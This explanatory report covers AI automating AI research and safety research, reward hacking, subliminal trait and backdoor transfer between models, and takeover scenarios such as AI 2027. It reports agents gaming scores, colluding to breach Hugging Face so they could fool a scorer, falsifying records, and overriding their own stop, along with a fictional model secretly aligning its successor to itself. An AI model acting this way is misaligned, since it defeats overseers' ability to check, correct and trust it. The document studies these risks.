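Even if checking work is much faster than doing it, people can fall behind when AI increases the amount to check. Suppose a person can review code five times as fast as they can write it. A team has ample time to review everything while people write the code, but once AI makes the team produce eight times as much, it can no longer review everything even if it does nothing else. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck there.

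### Letting AI do the reviewing

Anthropic now has Claude look for bugs and security flaws in proposed changes to its code before they are merged. In a retrospective test, the company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Some very good engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third is a real improvement, though most would still have got through.

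AI reviewers have done better on scientific papers. GeekWeek reports that researchers led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California gave the papers from the 2008 experiment to 15 language models. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the planted errors, and the weakest found more than half. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human reviewers, because nobody had told them to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found one that justified rejecting the paper.

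*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with 134 reviews by well-paid human experts. Three former journal editors judged ten of the AI-human pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'*. The sample was small, and the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. King and Worthington also cite a study of 119 articles in the journal BMJ Open, however, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did.

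If AI review is as good as Rust's results suggest, far fewer bad results would be missed in the illustrative example. An AI reviewer that recognised 96% of bad results could read all 30,000, and the chance of missing a single bad one would fall from 98% to 4%. If it also raised a false alarm on 1% of the good results, people would have about 300 alarms a day to investigate, which would take 15 reviewers.

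But this assumes that the agents' mistakes are like the errors planted in medical papers, and that the agents have no incentive to get past the reviewer. AI reviewers can be fooled, as Ananya reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (2026) in Science News. King and Worthington list excessive leniency and vulnerability to manipulation among the problems found in earlier studies. An agent trained to get its work approved could learn to exploit these weaknesses without intending to deceive anyone.

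A reviewer built on the same model as the researcher may share its blind spots. The 4% of errors it misses could be the ones the researcher tends to make, in which case a second copy would miss them too. So AI review helps most when there is too much for people to read. It helps less when they can't follow the work, because they may also be unable to tell whether the reviewer is right.

### Waiting for reviewers to catch up

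A company can also address the shortage of time directly by waiting to train or use the next model until people have finished examining the last one. OpenAI, for instance, now requires an alignment evaluation before its staff can use models like Astra internally.

Competition makes longer waits difficult. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. It thinks a pause by one company would achieve much less and would mainly change which company was ahead. That is a reasonable objection to a long pause, but a much weaker objection to delaying a model by a few weeks while reviewers finish their work.

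We don't yet know how willing companies are to wait. ETV Bharat points out that Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down. But Amodei published his call on 12 September 2026, when most of the period METR measured was over, so Anthropic's pace in 2027 will be a fairer test.

Waiting also helps only if people learn something in the meantime. If reviewers cannot follow the work at all, they need better ways of checking it. Developing those methods is safety research, which companies hope AI can speed up too.

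### Can AI do the safety research?

Anthropic has already tried this on one problem, in the experiment where Claude agents studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They ran it partly through Anthropic's fellowship programme, and asked whether AI agents could train ten kinds of bad behaviour, or "alignment failures", out of small language models. They chose failures that were widely studied and plausible in a model that people use.

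| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is working on |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that it has the information to know is false |
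| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, a group of agents first surveyed the research literature. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. The agents could see each other's results and build on them, but they could not use test data or copy answers from a more capable model. A method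 was disqualified if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 85% on a test, for example, has closed 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement.

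The agents found a method that worked for every failure. Anthropic's summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reports that they closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the untrained models in almost every case. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to do well on particular tests.

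Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

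Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing how they scored and the people could not. Revising was especially valuable because an idea that improved three tests out of four scored zero, and an agent could see which test had failed and try again. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts for each failure. Because the scores are noisy, the best one is likely to be partly luck, so the reported gap is probably too large.

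On deception, the agents' lead over people depends heavily on which results are compared. Anthropic reports that its agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human ideas closed 20%. But that 20% is the average of ideas from six people, and Anthropic also says that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues conclude more modestly that AI can try methods at a scale people can't match, and that people can then refine the promising ones.

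In another comparison, the team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The results were similar, so current agents may not need an expert to choose their direction on problems like these. They still depended on human research, since the agents in both groups began by reading the same literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique.

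Companies would eventually want AI to align models more capable than itself. As an early test, the team gave Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It used only about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its normal procedure. The efficiency figure is easy to over-interpret because the test covered only these ten failures and the unfinished model had already received some alignment training. The stronger model's two-point lead is also small.

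### Safety work without a score

Chen and colleagues later gave the paper a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The agents succeeded on "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that people had already identified, defined and built tests for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to safety research that is harder to score.

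Bowkis and colleagues argue that much of the most important safety research is of this harder kind. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, which take judgement. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a photograph. The dangerous ones are those that people consistently misjudge. Deciding whether a new model is safe could involve many of these, because researchers can't put it in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it proves.

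Their argument does not require any AI system to sabotage the research. Honest mistakes could be enough, particularly if they are related. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, it could be as high as 10%. AI researchers built on the same model are especially likely to share assumptions, and people reading many papers might take their agreement as independent confirmation.

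Other sciences have recovered from mistakes like this. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether, the substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists were wrong about it for decades without serious harm, until later experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. But with a sufficiently capable AI system, researchers might discover their mistake only by releasing a misaligned model.

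The argument is strongest for very capable systems and weaker for today's, whose misbehaviour people can often spot and correct after release. It also applies to human safety researchers, as Bowkis and colleagues accept, so it supports caution about any claim that a very capable system is safe. The case against automation in particular depends on AI's errors being harder to find than people's, which is plausible but largely untested. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this with problems that only experts can judge, to see whether AI assistance helps non-experts reach the right answer.

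Lermen adds that AI systems can often tell when they are being tested. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being tested in about 1% of test transcripts, but measurements of its internal activity suggested that it had recognised the test in about 29%. A good safety score is less reassuring if a model might behave differently outside the test. Capability scores are less affected, since a model can't easily fake being able to solve a problem. Lermen concludes that automation will speed up capability research much more than safety research.

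He also thinks that relying on AI to supervise AI is circular, because safety research is still trying to produce a trustworthy AI supervisor. The experiment by Chen and colleagues illustrates the problem on a small scale. Their monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score, and none of the cheating produced a method that the team reported. But the monitor relied partly on reading the agents' reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

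Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, describes a more hopeful plan in which AI could first do a great deal of the safety work that people can check, including building and testing better ways to check the rest. This plan seems the most promising, and the results from Chen and colleagues suggest that its first stage is practical, but its later stages depend on progress that nobody has yet demonstrated. One method for judging difficult work is to split it into smaller questions that people can answer. Bowkis and colleagues note, however, that some of those questions will still need expert judgement and nobody has a good way of combining the answers when their errors are related.

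Even measurable safety research may fall behind the development of new models. The agents could try about 150 methods per failure because each method took half an hour to train and could be tested quickly. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only after an AI agent has been working for days, which would make each method take far longer to test. If each test took three days, five agents in parallel would need 90 days to try 150 methods, and Anthropic finished training three new models in about that time.

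## How misaligned goals could arise and pass from one model to the next

A fault that reviewers miss in one model does more harm if the next model inherits it. For that to happen, training has to produce a goal that nobody intended, and the process of building the next model has to pass it on. There is good evidence that training can produce unintended behaviour. The evidence for inheritance comes mostly from small experiments, which may not reflect conditions at a large AI company.

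A "goal" in this sense is a tendency to work towards a particular result in many different situations. An AI system could have such a tendency without being conscious.

### How training can teach the wrong thing

Developers do not write goals into a model directly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. If cheating scores as well as honest work, training strengthens cheating too, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) illustrates it with a boat-racing game in which an AI agent learned to collect the same few targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

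Cheating has become more elaborate since then. In one example from OpenAI, an agent had to recreate a piece of software. It obtained the original through a flaw in the testing set-up, submitted a copy and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent had briefly questioned whether this was allowed.

A model can learn the wrong goal even if it never cheats to raise its training score. Suppose that in every training task, the user is satisfied exactly when the work is correct. A model that learned to satisfy users and a model that learned to do correct work would get the same scores. They would behave differently only once a user wanted to hear something false.

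A model that learns to behave badly on one task can also start behaving badly on others, which researchers call "emergent misalignment". *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues, who found that training a model on malicious code made it misbehave broadly.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar effect in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. "Production RL" is the reinforcement learning used to train the company's actual products. If learning to cheat also makes a model worse in other ways, a developer could produce a misaligned model just by using a carelessly written scoring program.

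*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent replication in a simple training environment designed to induce cheating. Averaged over four or five training runs per condition, models that learned to reward hack became more misaligned on other tests. Training the model in environments where cheating did not work helped, as did "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable there. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission is less likely to learn that breaking rules is acceptable in general.

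A third remedy failed. The researchers finetuned the model on synthetic documents, hoping to implant a belief that would protect it in a similar way. In tests the model behaved as if it held the belief, but learning to cheat still made it more misaligned. A developer who checked only for the belief would have thought the remedy worked.

### Traits hidden in training data

An AI system that helps build its successor could pass on a fault by writing some of the successor's training data, grading its answers, designing the tests it has to pass, or writing the code that trains it. This could happen by accident or on purpose. There are direct experiments on training data and grading, but much less evidence about tests and training code.

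Developers can filter out training data that openly shows a fault. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that filtering may not be enough, because a model's traits can pass through data unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the basic experiment. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers. They then train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. After this training, the student is sometimes much more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

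The effect can be large. Nief and colleagues ran the experiment with wolves on a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba. With the model's standard instructions, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. The increase was even larger with some other instructions.

The change that gives the teacher a preference for wolves also slightly alters which numbers it generates. The student has the same internal workings, so the easiest way for it to imitate those numbers is to change in a similar way, which gives it the preference for wolves too. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this mathematically. If the two models start out identical, a small enough step of imitation, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher on the measure used to train the teacher.

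The explanation gives no reason to expect the same change in a student with different internal workings. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, note that in the original experiments the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same failure between Qwen and OLMo, another family of open models. After training on numbers from an OLMo model with a preference for tigers, a Qwen student named tigers 2.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% before.

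So a company has more protection if it builds its next model from scratch than if it develops several versions from the same starting model, though even then the protection may be incomplete. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which traits passed between different designs when the data were ordinary language instead of numbers. Conversely, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the original finding but reports essentially no effect in one model, Ministral, even when teacher and student match.

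### Whether harmful traits pass in the same way

A fondness for wolves is a simple, harmless trait. Dubiński and colleagues, three of whom worked on the original study, tested whether more complicated traits can also pass through unrelated data. In one experiment, they made a teacher cheat at a chess game that it could win only by hacking the game, then trained students only on number sequences from that teacher. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training. Numbers from teachers without the tendency to cheat had no such effect.

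They also tested a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. The teacher answered in French if a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on its numbers answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names, although they had seen no names or French during training. A rule like this is hard to find by testing because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

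Critics can fairly call these experiments contrived, because the researchers deliberately gave the teachers their traits. In the chess experiment, the students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the numbers alone. Dubiński and colleagues wanted to test realistic dangers, such as a model with a secret loyalty to a government, but these are hard to create and measure reliably, so they tested stand-ins instead.

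Nief and colleagues raise a more technical objection, that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. Most of these experiments instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was also fragile. Student models that had picked up a preference for wolves mentioned them at most about 13% of the time when the researchers removed the standard instructions used in training.

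*Beyond Owls* does not answer the objection, since its students also all used LoRA. The best reply is that Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's commercial finetuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders cannot tell whether it uses LoRA. The experiments are good evidence that filtering data for visible faults does not guarantee clean data, but they provide little evidence about how often faults pass this way when a company trains a leading model.

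### Grading, tests and code

During reinforcement learning, companies often have one model grade another's answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a grader's preference can reach a student that never sees any text the grader wrote. They told a grader to love a particular animal and had a small student model write lists of invented words or numbers. The grader scored each list, and training reinforced those that scored better than the student's other attempts. In some cases the student came to favour the grader's animal more than a student whose grader was told to love a different one did.

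The preference travelled through details few people would think to check. Graders gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. For numbers, the relevant detail was their size.

These effects were small. Kim and Choi established a transfer in 17 of the 46 combinations they could test. They illustrate the scale with a shift of about 7% in the relative likelihood of the two animals, and in several of those 17 cases the animal that the student named hardly changed. The method also carried over to graders that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of those dispositions reached the student's answers. With a grader from a different model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer. Using an unrelated grader might therefore be a simple precaution, at least against this kind of hidden signal.

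The argument that misaligned goals could pass to the next model through test design and code rests more on reasoning than on experiment. An AI system that designs its successor's tests may not test for a flaw that they share. An error in the code that calculates rewards could do more damage, because training would repeatedly reinforce the wrong behaviour. Either problem could arise without bad intentions. People can check for both more easily than for a hidden signal in training data, because test plans and reward code are short enough to read.

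Deliberate interference is the most alarming possibility and has the least evidence behind it. The AI system would need a goal that it tried to preserve, some understanding that its successor might not share that goal, and an opportunity to interfere. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question, with a scenario taken from *AI 2027*, in which a model can choose to align its successor with its own values while making the successor appear to follow the official specification. Choosing that option would be worrying, but answering a hypothetical question is very different from carrying out the plan.

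### When faults accumulate

Even if faults pass from model to model, they build up only if they arrive faster than people remove them. A simple model makes the condition clear. Suppose each generation adds *a* new faults and developers remove a share *f* of the inherited ones. Then:

faults in the next model = (1 − f) × faults in this model + a

The level stops rising at a/f, where the number of faults removed equals the number added. In the table, the first model has one fault and each generation adds one new fault.

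| Share of inherited faults removed (f) | 2nd model | 5th model | 10th model | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | no limit |

This is only an illustration. Nobody has measured *a* or *f* for real models, and one serious fault can matter more than ten trivial ones. But it shows that inheritance alone does not make faults accumulate forever, because their number levels off as long as developers remove a fixed share of them each generation. With *f* at 0.1, however, the number takes 22 generations to get within 10% of its final level, so a company that looked only at its first few models would underestimate the eventual problem.

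Faults that tests miss lower *f*, the share of faults that developers remove in each generation. Suppose half of new faults are visible and developers remove 50% of those in each generation, while the other half are hidden and developers remove only 10%. With one new fault per generation, the number of visible faults settles at 1 and the number of hidden faults at 5, so five-sixths of the accumulated faults are hidden. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* describes a related danger, that testing favours models that merely appear aligned when test results decide which models contribute to the next generation.

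Vo and colleagues provide some evidence on how quickly an inherited trait fades when nobody tries to remove it. They trained a Qwen model to express a love of owls, had it write number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the filtered results. That copy then wrote the numbers used to train the next one, and the process continued for ten generations. On average across three such chains, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the teacher to 55.6% in the first student and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers.

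After the large initial drop, each generation kept about 86% of the trait at first and about 93% later. This corresponds roughly to an *f* that falls from 0.14 to 0.07, though the experiment measured the strength of one trait, not the number of faults. The three chains were also not typical, as Vo and colleagues chose two of them for teachers that produced plenty of usable numbers. In a fourth chain, the teacher wrote mostly text, so the filter removed nearly everything and the trait disappeared.

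The same experiment shows how a test can miss a fault. When Vo and colleagues removed the model's default instructions, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift toward the owl-loving teachers on every test question. A developer relying on the answers would have concluded that the trait was gone. The internal measurement is not yet practical, because building it required access to the original teachers, and someone looking for an unknown fault would have nothing to compare with.

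The outlook is worse if faults create other faults, for example because a misaligned model writes weaker tests. If each inherited fault causes *b* new ones, the final level becomes a/(f − b). With *a* at 1, *f* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.4, the final level is 10 instead of 2. If *b* is as large as *f*, there is no final level and the number of faults keeps growing. The "misalignment cycle" that Pistillo and colleagues describe could run out of control only if faults multiplied in this way, and the inheritance experiments did not test whether they can.

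### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that nobody had designed to misbehave broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published its account on 26 August. A separate report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out the same day. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

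OpenAI launched tens of thousands of supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

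On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a shared internal system. Other agents found it and replied. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat. They divided up the work, and about 700 took part in the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had been involved.

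The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks, so they had less reason to steal the answers. But after reading about ExploitGym online, they expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues infer that the main purpose of the attack was to find out how this scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. Their AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer. Many were also looking for solutions, a motive that OpenAI's account emphasises more.

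The agents were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the code, so the agents could have got full marks just by submitting it.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One agent continued after reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a person. The falsified records they found, in about 7% of the transcripts, were small trials of a technique meant to deceive the scorer. They saw only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

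Wijk and colleagues' conclusions about motive are uncertain. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing. The researchers did not notice it lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

OpenAI also looked for the origin of the behaviour in training. It found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training then reinforced them. OpenAI says this may have made the model more likely to cheat in the same way later. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during training. OpenAI believes this began because it had trained agents to work together on other tasks, and they kept doing so on tasks where they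 were supposed to work alone.

This resembles the mechanism in the reward-hacking experiments, but it occurred in a company's real training. But the analysis is OpenAI's own, because the outside investigators agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

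Neither report shows that the agents had a lasting goal. Most of what they did related to passing their current test. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no connection to the programs it was trying to replace. Some agents worked to benefit the group, even to the detriment of their own tasks, but that doesn't show that they would pursue the same aims in another setting.

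Goals in the incident spread through messages between agents running at the same time, so it also does not show a successor inheriting a fault. One agent stopped because it recognised that an action was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI has since locked away the internal model's weights.

### Weak controls or misaligned agents

On one sceptical reading, OpenAI is more to blame than the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, a team had noticed agents using a message board, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI had also left its usual monitoring switched off for these tests.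 It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Better controls would probably have prevented the attack. OpenAI later found that the model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. Weak controls made the attack on Hugging Face possible, but they don't explain why the agents attempted it. In automated research, agents would also work on the training systems and the monitoring, so a developer would have less room for such mistakes.

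Another objection is that people are reading human motives into software. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI saw no malicious intent, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A commenter on Cotra's personal account of the investigation suggested that the system was just trying very hard to finish its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful for that.

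This is probably the best explanation of the incident, and it fits the evidence better than rebellion by the agents. The behaviour is still not harmless, because the argument about loss of control does not depend on malice. Agents that break into another company's servers to pass a test are already pursuing something their developer did not intend. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the incident a major warning shot and says it might be the last.

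The simpler explanation suggests a remedy. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and asking for help or stopping safely. This could remove much of the tendency to cheat. But it could also teach models to stop only in the situations OpenAI thinks to test, which would make the fault harder to find in the next model.

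## How misaligned systems could end human control

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI could still shut them down. For people to lose control permanently, misaligned systems would need a reason to seek power, a way to get it, and enough of it that nobody could take it back. This could happen suddenly, starting inside the company that develops the systems, or gradually, if people handed over more and more decisions until they could no longer reverse course.

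### Why an AI system might seek power

Most of the philosophical argument rests on instrumental convergence, Bostrom's idea that the same few subgoals help with almost any final goal. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the debate by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, gives the example of a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing power. It would also have a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't prove theorems while it is off.

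A system that seeks power may not get any, but Bales and colleagues describe three ways it could succeed. It might be far better than people at tasks such as spreading misinformation, designing weapons or making money on the stock market. Many less capable systems might succeed by working together, because software is easy to copy. Or people might give AI systems power because doing so is useful. For example, a military might let AI control its drones. Automated research makes all three more likely, because its purpose is to produce more capable systems, and a company that automates its research runs thousands of copies of an AI system and gives them access to its code and chips.

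One objection is that a system clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see that its goals were wrong. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon defend a version of this. They accept that a system could be skilled at finding means to almost any end, but they think only a system that can also examine its own goals would threaten humanity. Bales and colleagues reply that some people have threatened large parts of humanity without coming to reject their goals. The reply seems right, and a system that was very good at hacking and planning could do great damage without examining its goals.

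Others point out that developers decide what to build and have a motive to make it safe, since a catastrophe would be bad for business. But companies may want to build safe systems and still be unable to. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI system to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and it learned to pick up shields for protection. When they moved it to a place without monsters, it kept collecting shields, because its training had never included a situation in which shields were useless.

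Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, raises a more difficult objection. He argues that the question is whether power would help with the goals that real systems have, rather than with most possible goals, and that training will narrow the range of goals. Bales and colleagues agree that both sides should say more about which goals are likely. OpenAI's agents provide a little evidence. The modest goal of scoring well on a test led hundreds of them to seek access that they were not supposed to have. But the reports on the incident do not show that the agents had a lasting goal, which a long campaign for power would require.

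Future systems might not have goals at all. Eric Drexler argues that developers can and should build advanced AI without them, while Joe Carlsmith thinks goal-directed systems are so useful that developers will build them on purpose or training will produce them anyway. Some theorists argue mathematically that a capable system would act as if it were maximising something, because otherwise it could be exploited. For example, a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up back where it started with less money. Bales and Elliott Thornley have separately replied that a system could avoid exploitation without acting like a maximiser. Carlsmith's practical argument seems stronger than the mathematical one, since companies already sell agents that pursue a task for hours.

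Bales and colleagues conclude that these questions are unsettled, and they advise reading the arguments as attempts to show that catastrophe is plausible rather than very likely. They also mention Peter Salib's objection that an AI system might avoid building a better one because it might be unable to control its successor's goals. A misaligned AI researcher would then have a reason to hold back its work, unless it found a way to give the successor its own goals.

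### The sudden route in *AI 2027*

This happens in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of the sudden route. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, a co-author, says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

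Adding details to a story makes it less likely to come true. If each of the six stages below had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 12% chance. Asking what each stage assumes is therefore more useful than asking whether the story will come true.

| Date in the story | What happens | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster | Help with coding speeds up research as a whole |
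| January–February 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace, and China steals it | Security lags behind capability, and the theft intensifies the race |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 takes over the coding, and does some of its reasoning in a form people cannot read | AI researchers make major discoveries, and the company gives up readable reasoning for better performance |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute anything useful | AI acquires research judgement as well as engineering skill |
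| September 2027 | Agent-4 speeds up algorithmic progress about 50-fold and plans to align its successor to itself | Training has given it lasting goals of its own, and its supervisors cannot tell |
| 2029–2030 | In one ending, AI systems run the economy through robots and then kill almost everyone | Governments trust the systems, and robots replace human workers within a few years |

AI 2027 allows for bottlenecks. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, yet algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast. Later, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think roughly 50 times as fast as people, but a shortage of computing power for experiments holds them back.

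OpenBrain loses control because its supervision fails. People need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work, so the company uses Agent-2 to help them. Agent-3 then has to supervise Agent-4, which is more capable and knows how to look good to Agent-3. Training has left Agent-4 with a drive to succeed at tasks and advance AI, and it treats everything else as an annoying constraint. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape. The decisive step is ordinary work that OpenBrain asks it to do on the company's own servers. Because Agent-4 appears aligned, it gets the job of designing Agent-5, which solves the problem that Salib describes.

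The story then splits into two endings, which the Chinese-language blog yfgit2012 (2025) summarises. In one, American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace in 2029 that is really a deal between the systems. Robots come to dominate the economy, and in 2030 an AI system releases a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes to slow down. The company restricts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in outside experts, discovers the plan and replaces Agent-4 with more transparent models. The outcome depends on whether people investigate before Agent-4 finishes its successor, so the September stage matters even to readers who find the robots and the biological weapon far-fetched.

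The story's early stages have held up fairly well, if METR is right about Anthropic. METR's estimates imply that the company is progressing at twice its old pace and would be progressing at 1.2 times that pace without AI, so AI makes its overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that about half of past AI progress came from better algorithms and the other half from more computing power. If AI's whole contribution came through algorithms, algorithmic progress at Anthropic would be about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without AI. The story's figure for January 2027 is between 2 and 3. Toby Ord's lower reading of the data gives about 1.6, which is close to the story's figure for early 2026.

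This is a rough comparison of one company with a fictional one, and the scenario depends on more than speed. In the scenario's January 2027, Agent-2 chooses research directions better than a quarter of OpenBrain's scientists. Real agents in the shadow evaluations of mid-2026 failed mainly at such choices. There is even less evidence for lasting hidden goals like Agent-4's, which the scenario's later stages require.

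### The gradual route

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any sudden jump in AI's abilities, even if each system did what its users asked. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function, and that reason would disappear if AI did the work instead.

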